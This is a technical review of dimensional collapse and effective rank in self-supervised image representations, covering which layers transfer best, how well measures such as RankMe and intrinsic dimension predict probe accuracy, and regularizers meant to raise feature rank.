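Supervised networks are a cleaner test because the training task is known. *Layer by layer, module by module* (Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues, 2026) probed a vision transformer trained on labelled ImageNet photographs. The less the new images resembled the training images, the worse the features from the last layers transferred. After fine-tuning on the new dataset, the last layer was best. Training on a task moves the useful features to the end of the network, as it did in Perception Encoder.

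In a larger study from November 2026, *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues also probed inside the layers of 15 vision transformers, using 18 datasets. None of the models was a contrastive image-text model. Choosing the best location instead of the usual output tended to help more on harder datasets (rank correlation 0.87, with difficulty measured by the average error of ordinary probes). Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because a probe that is already 99.6% accurate on flowers can gain at most 0.4 points. But in their test with corrupted CIFAR-10 images, stronger corruption also moved the best location to earlier layers, which limited room for improvement would not explain.

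In 65% of the 270 pairings of model and dataset, the best features came from the activation inside a layer's feed-forward network, which is usually wider than the layer's output. These features may help for the same reason a wider backbone does, since both give the probe more coordinates.

### Rank and accuracy at the same layers

These experiments don't show whether the late layers transfer badly because they have lost dimensions. The best evidence that lost dimensions are the cause comes from supervised networks. *The Tunnel Effect* (2023) reports that the numerical rank of the features dropped sharply through the last layers, which it calls the tunnel, and that probes on classes from another dataset lost accuracy over the same layers. When the training task had more classes, the tunnel was shorter and the accuracy dropped later. Rank and transfer therefore changed together across tasks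 as well as across layers. But a task with more classes also requires the network to keep more distinctions, so specialisation to the labels would produce the same pattern even if rank were not the cause.

*LAYERSCOPE* (Arcos-Holzinger, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) measured RankMe and accuracy at every layer of seven video and multimodal networks. Three were trained contrastively: X-CLIP, which matches videos with text, and two sizes of PE-AV, which match video, sound and text. The table gives accuracy on UCF101, a dataset of human action videos, for a linear probe trained on eight examples per class.

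| Network | Best layer | Accuracy at the best layer | Accuracy at the last layer | Accuracy of the standard output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PE-AV Small | 1 of 4 | 93.4% | 92.5% | 87.6% |
| PE-AV Large | 1 of 4 | 92.8% | 89.6% | 89.9% |
| X-CLIP | 12 of 12 | 83.6% | 83.6% | 91.5% |

Removing the top of the network would have helped with PE-AV and hurt with X-CLIP, whose standard output was best by eight points. That output may combine the video's parts differently from the simple average used for the layers, so depth may not explain the whole difference. On text-to-video search, the task closest to what they were trained on, all three networks did best at or near their last layers.

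In X-CLIP, RankMe and accuracy generally rose together from layer to layer, and the late layers did not lose rank. PE-AV is more relevant because its late layers were worse, but Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues do not report correlations for it, since four layers are too few to correlate. In Gemma 4, a language model trained to predict the next token, layers with higher RankMe tended to be less accurate on UCF101.

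They also tested RankMe as a way to choose a layer without labels. Over 21 comparisons, the layer with the highest RankMe scored on average 1.4 points below the best layer, and the last layer scored 2.5 points below. The medians were almost equal (0.8 and 0.9 points), and much of the difference in the averages comes from one comparison in which Gemma 4's last layer scored 17 points below its best.

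Several of the earlier results are also hard to explain by rank alone. Same-class pairs push all images of a class towards one point, yet using them made the projector output the best layer for ImageNet in Bordes and colleagues' 2022 experiment. In Perception Encoder, tracking began to drop when attention stopped being local, which changes where information sits in the image. Changing the positive pairs or fine-tuning on a new task changes which layer is best, which is strong evidence that late layers specialise to the loss. However, none of these studies changed the rank of a late layer while keeping the training task the same, so the evidence that low rank in those layers causes poor transfer is only correlational.

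## Whether effective rank predicts transfer

Engineers who train several versions of a network without labels must decide which one to keep. Testing each version with a linear probe takes labels and computing time. In *IDEST*, Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot (2026) timed one such probe at more than five hours for a vision transformer with a billion parameters. Effective rank needs only unlabelled images and one pass through the network. It predicts transfer fairly well when the candidates come from one training method and differ in a single setting. It predicts transfer less well across networks of different kinds, and during a single run it can rise while the features get worse.

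### Choosing between runs of one method

Garrido and colleagues tested RankMe, the entropy-based effective rank, on 110 ResNet-50 networks and 11 datasets. They trained each network with SimCLR, VICReg, one of two VICReg variants, or DINO, and within each method they varied settings such as the temperature, loss weights, learning rate and weight decay. They computed RankMe on the projector output for ImageNet images and compared it with the accuracy of linear probes on the backbone features. The projector had 2,048 outputs, as many as the backbone, so its width did not restrict the rank.

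Among networks trained with the same method, those with higher rank usually had higher accuracy, most clearly for DINO. The pattern also held with a three-layer nonlinear probe and with a nearest-neighbour classifier. On the satellite images of EuroSAT, the accuracies were too close together to show any relationship. On Stanford Cars, the best VICReg network did not have the highest rank, and a few networks reached full rank but performed badly. Garrido and colleagues conclude that high rank is necessary for good accuracy but does not guarantee it.

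They then used RankMe to choose settings. In each of nine searches they varied one setting, picked the network with the highest RankMe score, and compared it with the network that scored best with a probe on labelled ImageNet images.

| Setting varied | ImageNet, chosen by labels | ImageNet, chosen by RankMe | Average of 11 datasets, chosen by labels | Average of 11 datasets, chosen by RankMe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
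| VICReg, covariance weight | 68.2% | 67.8% | 68.7% | 67.7% |
| VICReg, invariance weight | 68.2% | 67.9% | 68.7% | 68.3% |
| VICReg, learning rate | 68.6% | 68.2% | 68.9% | 68.7% |
| VICReg, weight decay | 68.0% | 67.8% | 68.7% | 68.3% |
| SimCLR, temperature | 68.5% | 67.1% | 68.7% | 67.5% |
| SimCLR, learning rate | 68.5% | 68.0% | 68.7% | 68.4% |
| SimCLR, weight decay | 68.3% | 68.3% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
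| DINO, teacher temperature | 72.3% | 72.2% | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| DINO, student temperature | 72.4% | 72.4% | 72.5% | 72.5% |

Choosing by rank lost about 0.4 points of accuracy on average, both on ImageNet and over all the datasets. The candidates differed enough in quality that a worse rule could lose more. A rival rule, which picks the network whose spectrum decays with an exponent closest to 1, lost 2.2 points on average. In the search over SimCLR's weight decay, it picked a network with 32.3% accuracy on ImageNet, while the best network had 68.3%.

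The losses on some datasets are larger than the averages. On Stanford Cars, the VICReg network with the highest rank in the search over the covariance weight scored 51.1%, and the one chosen by labels scored 55.7%. In the search over SimCLR's temperature, the figures were 51.5% and 54.4%. On CLEVR, where the task is to count objects in computer-generated scenes, the network with the highest rank in the temperature search scored 3.9 points below the one chosen by labels. Every selected network scored 75.0% on Food-101, so that dataset adds a gap of zero to each average.

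Rank was also a poor guide to temperature when Garrido and colleagues trained on iNaturalist. The SimCLR network with the highest rank reached 27.14% there, against 28.60% for the best one, and was 0.9 points worse on the other datasets. For VICReg's covariance weight, choosing by rank lost only 0.07 points on iNaturalist and gained 0.2 on the other datasets. Rank is therefore least helpful for choosing temperature, the only setting in these searches that is specific to the contrastive loss.

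The choice of images had little effect on the order of the networks. Across networks, RankMe scores on ImageNet and on other datasets had a correlation above 0.99, although the scores on other datasets were lower. *Mind the Gap* (2026) uses RankMe to judge how well a pathology model handles tissue images at different magnifications. Models trained at one magnification scored lower the further the test magnification was from it. Here the network stays the same and the images change, so a lower score may mean that the features have collapsed on unfamiliar images, or only that those images differ less from one another.

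Mordacq and colleagues ran a similar test with new networks and got less encouraging results. They trained a ResNet-50 with VICReg, a small vision transformer with DINO, and a larger one with I-JEPA, which predicts the features of hidden image blocks from the visible ones. In nine searches, each varying one setting, the network with the highest RankMe was the best on ImageNet four times and the worst four times. In all three I-JEPA searches, it scored 4.5 to 10.5 points below the best network. Mordacq and colleagues suggest that I-JEPA is less prone to dimensional collapse, so a test for collapse is less informative about it. But the DINO network with the highest RankMe was also the worst in the search over the learning rate, at 63.6% when the best had 69.1%, and Garrido and colleagues had found their clearest trend with DINO.

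### Low rank and low loss together

Rank alone may predict accuracy poorly because a network can avoid collapse without learning much. Li, Efros and Pathak (2022), in *Understanding Collapse in Non-Contrastive Siamese Representation Learning*, studied this in SimSiam, a method without negatives. SimSiam trains the network to predict its output for one view of an image from its output for another, and blocks the gradient through the output being predicted.

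They trained 22 networks, all ResNet-18 or ResNet-34, on between 1% and 100% of ImageNet or with the images in different orders. Their measure of collapse starts from the sorted singular values of the backbone features. It adds them up one at a time, records the share of the total reached at each step, and averages these shares:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{i}\sigma_j}{\sum_{k=1}^{d}\sigma_k}$$

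In a wide layer, the result is about 0.5 if the spectrum is flat and 1 if a single direction holds all the variance, so a higher value means more collapse. They then fitted a linear formula that predicts each network's probe accuracy on ImageNet.

| Quantities in the formula | Share of the variation in accuracy explained ($R^2$) |
|---|---|
| Collapse measure | 0.21 |
| Training loss | 0.06 |
| Both | 0.95 |

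The loss and the degree of collapse are useful together because collapsed features are easier to predict, which lowers the loss. A low loss can therefore mean either that the network has learned to match views well or that its features have collapsed. The ResNet-18 trained on 1% of ImageNet did not collapse. The one trained on 5% collapsed slightly but had a much lower loss, and it had the best nearest-neighbour accuracy of all the ResNet-18 networks in the experiment on dataset size.

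The $R^2$ of 0.95 measures how well the formula fits the same networks used to set its coefficients. Li and colleagues propose using the formula to rank new models without labels, but Garrido and colleagues object that a different method or dataset could need different coefficients, and finding those requires labelled accuracies. Li and colleagues also predict accuracy on ImageNet itself, so their experiment shows why rank alone can fail but not whether the combination predicts transfer.

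### Comparing published models

Engineers more often choose between models that other people have already trained. Arputharaj and colleagues collected 260 of these, 209 trained with labels, 32 without, and 19 with both. They computed RankMe and several alternative measures on the backbone features, then calculated each measure's rank correlation with the accuracy of a linear classifier on six datasets. This correlation is 1 if the measure and accuracy put the models in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite.

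One rival is the stable rank, which falls when a single direction dominates. Another, the self-clustering score, measures how far the features are from an even spread over a sphere. It rescales each feature vector to unit length, $\tilde x_i$, and compares the squared cosine similarities of all pairs with the total $E$ expected from an even spread:

$$\frac{\sum_{i,j}(\tilde x_i^\top \tilde x_j)^2 - E}{N^2 - E}, \qquad E = N + \frac{N(N-1)}{d}$$

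The self-clustering score is 0 for an even spread and 1 when all the vectors are the same. Arputharaj and colleagues print the formula without the square, but only the squared version gives these two values. A third score, diffusion spectral entropy, gave almost exactly the reverse of the self-clustering order, so it adds no separate evidence.

The remaining rival is intrinsic dimension, which counts coordinates along the surface where the features lie. The estimator used here, called TwoNN, looks at the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ from each feature vector to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In one dimension the second neighbour is typically twice as far away as the first. In ten dimensions it is typically only 7% further, because a small increase in radius takes in much more space. If the density of points is roughly constant nearby, the best estimate from $N$ points is

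$$\hat d = \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\big(r_{2,i}/r_{1,i}\big)}$$

Higher values are supposed to be better for RankMe and the stable rank, and lower values for the other two. These are the correlations with accuracy over all 260 models.

| Dataset | RankMe | Stable rank | Self-clustering | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (objects) | 0.24 | 0.23 | not significant | −0.60 |
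| ImageNet (objects) | 0.22 | not significant | not significant | −0.63 |
| Food-101 | 0.38 | 0.41 | −0.30 | −0.37 |
| Flowers-102 | not significant | 0.41 | −0.26 | −0.76 |
| Places-365 (scenes) | 0.46 | 0.30 | −0.27 | −0.18 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 0.42 | −0.26 | not significant | −0.21 |

Only intrinsic dimension had a significant correlation on every dataset, and Arputharaj and colleagues call it the most reliable measure. Its correlations were about as strong with a nearest-neighbour classifier. Its correlations were much weaker for scenes and satellite images than for most of the object datasets, and RankMe had stronger correlations on both.

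The ranking changes when the models are grouped by architecture. The table gives the range of correlations across the six datasets and how many were significant.

| Architecture | Models | RankMe | Significant | Intrinsic dimension | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 52 | 0.36 to 0.82 | 6 of 6 | −0.95 to −0.05 | 5 of 6 |
| RegNet | 63 | 0.70 to 0.94 | 6 of 6 | −0.64 to −0.25 | 4 of 6 |
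| ResNet | 64 | 0.55 to 0.84 | 6 of 6 | −0.62 to 0.28 | 2 of 6 |
| Vision transformer | 55 | 0.18 to 0.65 | 5 of 6 | −0.91 to −0.06 | 5 of 6 |

Within an architecture, RankMe had a significant correlation in 23 of 24 cases, and intrinsic dimension did in 16. RankMe did badly over the whole collection because architectures differ in their typical width and accuracy. For example, a ResNet with 2,048 features can easily have a higher RankMe than a more accurate vision transformer with 768.

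Much of the success within an architecture may also come from width. Larger models of one architecture are usually both wider and more accurate, and a wider layer allows a higher RankMe. When Arputharaj and colleagues divided RankMe by the width, only one of the 24 correlations was still significantly positive, and eight were significantly negative. Dividing by width is an imperfect correction, since it lowers the score of a wider layer even if its spectrum decays at the same rate. Still, the result suggests that RankMe partly measures the size of the model. For intrinsic dimension, Arputharaj and colleagues controlled for the number of parameters directly, and the correlation remained significant on every dataset except Places-365.

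The 32 models trained without labels are closest to the subject of dimensional collapse, and RankMe did poorly on them.

| Dataset | RankMe | Stable rank | Self-clustering | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | not significant | 0.66 | −0.81 | −0.69 |
| ImageNet | not significant | 0.43 | −0.73 | −0.46 |
| Food-101 | not significant | 0.75 | −0.91 | −0.73 |
| Flowers-102 | not significant | 0.89 | −0.89 | −0.88 |
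| Places-365 | 0.41 | 0.52 | −0.63 | −0.52 |
| EuroSAT | 0.62 | 0.37 | not significant | not significant |

Weak directions count for much less in the stable rank than in RankMe, so accuracy in these models seems to be more closely associated with having no dominant direction than with having many weak ones. The measures ranked quite differently for the 209 supervised models, where RankMe was significant on five datasets, intrinsic dimension on three and self-clustering on none.

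Most of the 32 models belong to the VICReg and DINO families, so the results are only indirect evidence about InfoNCE. Newer and larger models in a family also tend to differ from older and smaller ones in many ways, and with so few models, any of these differences could produce a correlation.

### Why a low intrinsic dimension goes with accuracy

Mordacq and colleagues found that as a DINO network's accuracy rose during training, its RankMe, a measure of effective rank, also rose, while its intrinsic dimension fell. They interpret this as compressing the input onto a simple surface while spreading that surface widely. The two changes are compatible because a strongly curved surface, like a coiled wire, can have a high effective rank and a low intrinsic dimension.

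They also give a theoretical reason to prefer a low intrinsic dimension. If a network fits its $N$ training examples exactly, and its error changes smoothly over a surface of dimension $d$, the error on new examples scales at most like

$$N^{-1/d}$$

The bound on error scales as $N^{-1/d}$, where $d$ is the intrinsic dimension of the features, and this is roughly the distance from a new point to the nearest of $N$ training points. Halving it requires $2^d$ times as many examples, which is 32 times as many for $d = 5$ and about a million for $d = 20$. Because this is only a bound, two networks with the same intrinsic dimension can have different errors. The bound also assumes that the features still contain what the task needs, which fails under complete collapse, where the intrinsic dimension is zero and the features are useless.

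TwoNN assumes that points fall randomly, so it can fail on regular data. If points are evenly spaced along a curve, each point's two nearest neighbours are equally far away, the logarithm of the ratio of their distances is zero, and the estimate is infinite. Mordacq and colleagues demonstrated this on a helix. Their measure, IdEst, uses the minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of lines that connects all the points. For $n$ random points on a surface of dimension $d$, the tree's length grows in proportion to $n^{(d-1)/d}$. If the number of points doubles, the length hardly changes on a curve, but grows by 41% on a flat sheet and by 87% in ten dimensions. IdEst can therefore measure the length for samples of several sizes to estimate $d$.

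Across 33 published models trained with 14 methods, IdEst computed on backbone features had a rank correlation of −0.74 with ImageNet probe accuracy, compared with 0.49 for RankMe. IdEst measured on ImageNet also correlated strongly with accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two versions of iNaturalist, so it appears to predict transfer as well as performance on ImageNet.

Mordacq and colleagues attribute RankMe's weaker result to the limit set by the output width. For example, the seven-billion-parameter DINOv3 network was far from the RankMe trend, although its accuracy (88.4%) was close to that of the much smaller Large version (87.2%). Image-text models such as CLIP and EVA-CLIP fit the IdEst trend least well, so IdEst is least reliable for the most common current form of contrastive training. Mordacq and colleagues attribute this poor fit to the narrow cone in which these models place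 their features.

IdEst was not consistently better for choosing settings. In the table, each measure is used to select one network from all the runs of a method, regardless of which setting varied.

| Method | Range of ImageNet accuracy | Chosen by RankMe | Chosen by IdEst |
|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg, ResNet-50 | 37.5% to 69.1% | 69.1% | 65.5% |
| DINO, small vision transformer | 48.4% to 69.1% | 63.6% | 65.5% |
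| DINO, ResNet-50 | 57.9% to 68.4% | 67.3% | 67.6% |
| I-JEPA, base vision transformer | 49.0% to 66.5% | 61.9% | 66.4% |

Both measures avoided the worst networks, but each selected a network more than three points below the best one in two of the four cases. RankMe selected the best VICReg network, possibly because VICReg's loss rewards features that vary in many uncorrelated directions.

### Rank at the projector and at the backbone

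The RankMe study measured rank on the projector output, while the two comparisons of published models measured it on the backbone features. The search over SimCLR's temperature shows that the choice of layer can reverse the result.

| Features used for the probe | Network chosen by labels | Network chosen by projector rank |
|---|---|---|
| Projector output, ImageNet | 56.9% | 56.5% |
| Projector output, average of ten other datasets | 54.7% | 56.4% |
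| Backbone, ImageNet | 68.5% | 67.1% |
| Backbone, average of ten other datasets | 68.7% | 67.6% |

In the network with the highest projector rank, the projector output transferred better by 1.7 points, but the backbone transferred worse by 1.1 points. Garrido and colleagues justify their method by an almost monotonic link between the accuracies of the two layers. This link is strong across all their networks, but among runs that differ in temperature, it failed for the network with the highest projector rank. This agrees with Bordes and colleagues' finding that changing the temperature affects the projector output much more than the backbone.

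Measuring the backbone instead is not enough to fix the problem. When Arputharaj and colleagues did so, RankMe was significant on only two datasets for the models trained without labels. No study here measures RankMe at both layers of the same large set of contrastive networks, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the layer and how much from mixing methods, widths and architectures.

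### Following a single run

Rank could also help an engineer decide when to stop training or which saved version of a network to keep. Kakati (2026), in *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, tested this on simulated images of particle showers. Each image was generated from three known factors, two for the shower's shape and one for its energy. The two views in a positive pair shared all three factors and differed only in random graininess, so the training objective never required the network to discard a factor.

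Kakati trained a vision transformer with 0.7 million parameters and 96 features using LeJEPA, which pushes the projector output towards an isotropic Gaussian. At each saved checkpoint, Kakati fitted a regularised linear regression to predict the three factors from the frozen features. Kakati measured how much the network had learned by its readability, the average share of the factors' variation that the regression explained on new images.

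In nine of ten runs, readability rose, dropped abruptly and never returned to its peak. Over the same period, the training loss continued to trend downward and the features' RankMe rose. Nonlinear probes did not recover the lost readability. The network almost always lost the same mixture of the three factors, while other mixtures stayed readable. Ten runs of a masked autoencoder, which learns by reconstructing hidden parts of an image, showed no decline in readability on the same data.

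RankMe can rise when the features lose a factor. Suppose the features have 96 directions, of which three each carry one factor, with a singular value of 10, and the other 93 carry noise, with a singular value of 1. RankMe is about 70. If one factor fades until its direction is no stronger than the noise, the spectrum becomes more even and RankMe rises to about 76, although only two of the three factors remain. In Kakati's runs, the features also had a large shared offset, and RankMe rose partly because the offset's share of the spectrum shrank. This was not the whole cause, since RankMe still rose in 11 of 13 declining runs after the average feature vector was subtracted.

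The other measures did no better. Kakati followed eleven signals that need no labels, including the loss, the stable rank and the self-clustering score. The declining runs scored better on eight of them than the runs that did not decline. The eight included intrinsic dimension, the most reliable measure for comparing finished models. RankMe at the projector stayed above 15.9 out of a possible 16 throughout, so it gave no sign of the decline.

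Kakati then picked the checkpoint with the highest RankMe from each run. In all 28 declining runs of this test, that checkpoint came at or after the start of the decline. Its readability was a median of 0.21 below that of the best checkpoint. The median gap was the same for the last checkpoint and for the one with the lowest training loss.

The experiment used one image generator, very small networks and a simplified version of LeJEPA with two views per image instead of the recommended ten. When Kakati raised the weight of the Gaussian term to its recommended value, only three of ten runs declined. No run declined when the shapes in the two views matched only partly. A network trained with SimCLR's loss never moved away from its starting point on these images, so the experiment doesn't show whether contrastive training has the same problem.

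In a search over settings, a bad learning rate or loss weight can keep a network from learning much, leaving it with low rank and low accuracy, and RankMe is good at flagging such networks. Within one run, the settings are fixed and rank tends to rise as the network learns more directions, so choosing the highest rank usually means keeping a late checkpoint. This is harmless if accuracy also keeps rising, as in the DINO run of Mordacq and colleagues, but choosing by rank will miss a decline in accuracy that leaves the spectrum more even.

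*Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) supports the idea of a common cause, with evidence from a different kind of matrix, the weights that turn a language model's features into word predictions. It concludes that good settings produce both high performance and high effective rank, and that the rank does not cause the performance. The two did not rise together under strong weight decay, which raised the rank but lowered performance.

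Whether effective rank rises or falls can even depend on what has gone wrong in training. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) compares damaged and healthy training of language models from a shared starting point. Duplicated training data raised RankMe by 96 to 109, compared with about 2 in healthy training. Too high a learning rate lowered it by 5 to 16, though RankMe with the average subtracted rose in two of the three runs. An engineer who watches only for falling rank would therefore miss the damage from duplicated data.

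## Whether raising the rank improves transfer

Good training settings tend to raise both rank and accuracy, so the correlation between them does not show whether higher rank makes features better. To test this, researchers change the training so that the network uses more directions, then compare it with a network trained without the change. Some methods penalize collapse in the projector output, some in the weights and some in the backbone features. Accuracy usually rises, often by a point or less. Only one of these methods, a 2026 penalty on the backbone features, comes with broad tests on other datasets, and those tests changed several things besides the rank.

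### Penalties on the projector output

Barlow Twins (2021) and VICReg (2022), which do not use negatives, penalize correlated coordinates in the projector output. Both replaced SimCLR's whole loss, so comparing them with SimCLR does not isolate the effect of rank. Varying the weight of VICReg's covariance term is a better test, since that weight controls how strongly the loss spreads the output. When Garrido and colleagues did this, the network with the highest effective rank scored a point lower on average than the one they chose using labels. The projector output can also have high rank while the backbone features have low rank, and then the penalty does little for the features that later tasks use.

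Jeong, Kim and Hero (2025), in *Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning*, kept SimCLR's contrastive loss but made the outputs random. For each view, their variational SimCLR computes a mean $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for each of 128 coordinates. Training draws a random output from the normal distribution with these values, rescales it to unit length and applies InfoNCE. It also adds the penalty

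$$\frac{1}{2d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\big(\sigma_i^2 + \mu_i^2 - 1 - \log \sigma_i^2\big)$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates. The sum, with its factor of one half, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the view's distribution with a standard normal one, which has mean 0 and variance 1 in every coordinate.

The penalty applies to each view separately, and on its own it would give every image the same distribution, which is complete collapse. The spectrum probably flattens because the noise makes the contrastive loss favour spreading variance evenly across coordinates. Suppose the noise has variance 1 in each coordinate and the means of different images have a total variance of 10. The penalty on the means is the same however that variance is divided among the coordinates. If one coordinate has all of it, an output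 can carry at most $\tfrac12\log_2 11 \approx 1.7$ bits of information about which image it came from. If ten coordinates have equal shares, the limit is 5 bits. InfoNCE rewards the network for telling images apart, and the even spread allows it to do that better.

Jeong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 whose spectrum was much flatter than SimCLR's on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with nearly twice as many dominant components on CIFAR-100. They also applied the change to supervised contrastive learning. The table gives the accuracy of a linear classifier.

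| Dataset | SimCLR | Variational SimCLR | Supervised contrastive | Variational version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 78.42% | 81.48% | 93.60% | 93.85% |
| CIFAR-100 | 49.56% | 54.58% | 70.79% | 71.66% |
| Caltech-256 | 43.14% | 48.50% | 87.06% | 83.06% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 38.95% | 37.70% | 57.60% | 48.30% |
| STL-10 | 60.44% | 60.11% | 75.88% | 75.76% |

SimCLR gained three to five points on three datasets and lost a little on two. Jeong and colleagues considered both losses within experimental variance. But top-five accuracy on STL-10 also fell, from 95.8% to 92.0%, and the supervised version lost nine points on Tiny-ImageNet. They plotted spectra only for the two CIFAR datasets, where accuracy rose. If the spectrum also flattened on Tiny-ImageNet, higher rank went with worse features there.

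Even on CIFAR, the experiment does not isolate rank, because the method also adds noise and penalizes long output vectors. The plotted vectors may be the random outputs rather than their means, in which case the noise fills some of the empty directions. The results also do not measure transfer, because the classifier used the 128 means rather than a wider set of backbone features, and each network was tested on the kind of images it was trained on.

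### Penalties on the weights

A layer can also lose a direction because its weights shrink along it. Manna and colleagues, who argue that this happens mainly in the layer next to the loss, add a penalty on that layer's weight matrix $W$:

$$\alpha\,\|WW^\top - I\|_F^2, \qquad \alpha = 0.1$$

Entry $(i,j)$ of $WW^\top$ is the dot product of the weights feeding outputs $i$ and $j$. The penalty is therefore zero when the weights for each output have length 1 and are perpendicular to the weights for every other output. All the singular values of $W$ are then 1, so the layer does not shrink any output direction. WeRank, the 2024 method, applies a penalty of this kind to every layer.

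Manna and colleagues compared the two approaches after 200 epochs of training. They used a ResNet-50 on the 100-class ImageNet subset and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR, and scored the features with a nearest-neighbour classifier.

| Training | No penalty | WeRank, all layers | Last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet subset, no projector | 45.82% | 44.68% | 46.82% |
| CIFAR-10, no projector | 84.5% | 84.9% | 85.1% |
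| CIFAR-100, no projector | 52.8% | 52.6% | 53.1% |
| CIFAR-10, DirectCLR | 85.2% | 85.4% | 85.5% |
| CIFAR-100, DirectCLR | 53.2% | 53.0% | 53.2% |
| CIFAR-10, with projector | 86.1% | 86.5% | 86.3% |
| CIFAR-100, with projector | 56.3% | 56.8% | 57.5% |

The last-layer penalty beat WeRank in six of the seven rows, but most of the differences are too small to trust. Manna and colleagues give one number per setting, with no spread over repeated runs. On the ImageNet subset's 5,000 validation images, an accuracy near 46% has a standard error of about 0.7 points from chance alone. The largest gain from the last-layer penalty, 1.2 points, came from CIFAR-100 with a projector. They did not report results for the ImageNet subset with a projector, which is how engineers normally train.

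Without a projector, the penalty raised the singular values of the CIFAR features across all dimensions but recovered little of the accuracy that a projector adds. It recovered 0.6 of 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 of 3.5 points on CIFAR-100. If low rank were the main reason that networks without a projector do worse, the penalty should have recovered much more. Either rank is a small part of what the projector contributes, or the restored directions carried little that the classifier could use.

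Manna and colleagues attribute WeRank's worse performance on the ImageNet subset to over-regularization, since perpendicular weights in every layer limit the functions the network can compute. They did not plot the spectra of the WeRank networks, so another possible explanation is that WeRank failed to raise the rank. They report that raising $\alpha$ above 0.1, which pushes the weights harder towards full rank, made performance worse.

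The theoretical guarantees for rank regularization are weaker than its name suggests. Perpendicular unit-length weights ensure only that the output varies along every direction at least as much as the input does along its weakest one, so the last layer can still pass on low variance from its input. Manna and colleagues also prove that such weights preserve at least as much of the information shared by two views as unconstrained weights that use the same input directions. They preserve strictly more only if the unconstrained layer loses a direction completely, because rescaling can reverse any partial shrinking.

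### Layer balance

The penalty that Demirel and colleagues place on the backbone features comes from a calculation about two linear layers, $W_2W_1$. The first layer stands for the backbone and the second for whatever follows it. The balance between the layers is

$$\Delta = W_2^\top W_2 - W_1 W_1^\top$$

Under gradient flow, $\Delta = W_2^\top W_2 - W_1W_1^\top$ stays constant during training, which Jing and colleagues used to show that neighbouring layers align. If the starting weights give $\Delta = \lambda I$ with $\lambda$ negative, then $W_1W_1^\top = W_2^\top W_2 + |\lambda| I$ throughout training. Every singular value of $W_1$ is therefore always at least $\sqrt{|\lambda|}$, so the first layer cannot lose rank.

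A direction that the whole network stretches by $s$ gets the following stretch from each layer:

$$a^2 = \frac{|\lambda| + \sqrt{\lambda^2 + 4s^2}}{2} \;\text{ in the first layer}, \qquad b^2 = a^2 - |\lambda| \;\text{ in the second}$$

The table compares equal layers with a balance of −2.

| Stretch by the whole network | First layer, $\lambda = 0$ | Second layer, $\lambda = 0$ | First layer, $\lambda = -2$ | Second layer, $\lambda = -2$ |
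|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.55 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1.42 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.41 | 0 |

If the two layers are equal, both suppress a direction, so a direction that disappears from the output also disappears from the hidden features. When the balance is negative, the second layer does nearly all the suppressing. If that layer is a projector that engineers later discard, the backbone can keep directions that the output loses.

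Setting the balance through the starting weights is hard in a deep network, so Demirel and colleagues looked for a training penalty with the same result. They apply weight decay of strength $w$ to both layers and add a term that acts only on the first layer, $-\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\log\det(W_1W_1^\top)$. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, so minus its logarithm grows without limit as any eigenvalue approaches zero. The gradients from the task change $W_1W_1^\top$ and $W_2^\top W_2$ equally and cancel in $\Delta$, which leaves

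$$\frac{d\Delta}{dt} = -2w\,\Delta - 2\gamma I$$

The balance approaches $-\gamma/w$ in every direction, whatever the data and the starting weights. In a test with two 8×8 layers, $w = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.2$, the predicted balance was −2, and the eigenvalues of $\Delta$ ended between −2.005 and −1.984.

These calculations concern linear layers trained to predict given targets, not contrastive learning. In networks with ReLU units, training no longer preserves the full matrix $\Delta$, and the theory is only a rough guide. Demirel and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 50 hidden units and no penalty, starting from several negative balances. The effective rank of the hidden features, as a fraction of its maximum, rose from 0.47 to 0.58 when the balance was −1, but to 0.64 when it was −0.25. Negative balances gave higher rank than zero or positive ones, as the theory suggests, but among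 the negative balances, the strongest gave the lowest rank.

### The log-determinant penalty on features

For real networks, Demirel and colleagues apply the penalty directly to the covariance of the features. With mean $\mu$, covariance $\Sigma$ and $d$ dimensions, SACReg (spectral anti-collapse regularizer) is

$$\tfrac12\Big[\|\mu\|^2 + \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma - \log\det(\Sigma + \varepsilon I) - d\Big]$$

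The trace $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma$ is the total variance, and the small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the logarithm finite. With zero mean and $\varepsilon = 0$, the penalty is a sum over the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, and each eigenvalue $v$ contributes

$$\frac{v - \ln v - 1}{2}$$

The total is lowest, at zero, when every eigenvalue is 1 and the features are isotropic. Variational SimCLR uses the same formula, but its variance describes the noise around one view, while here the variance describes how images differ from one another. SACReg therefore penalizes complete collapse more than any other loss of variance, even though complete collapse would satisfy the variational penalty.

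The log-determinant penalizes nearly empty directions much more strongly than the weight penalty of Manna and colleagues does. The table compares the two penalties, without their coefficients, for a linear layer whose inputs have variance 1 in every direction.

| Output variance along a direction | Log-determinant penalty | Weight penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.81 | 9.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
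| 0.01 | 1.81 | 0.98 |
| 0.0001 | 4.11 | 1.00 |

When the variance along a direction falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the weight penalty hardly changes, but the log-determinant penalty more than doubles. Demirel and colleagues set $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, so a direction with zero variance adds a penalty of about 4.1 instead of an infinite one.

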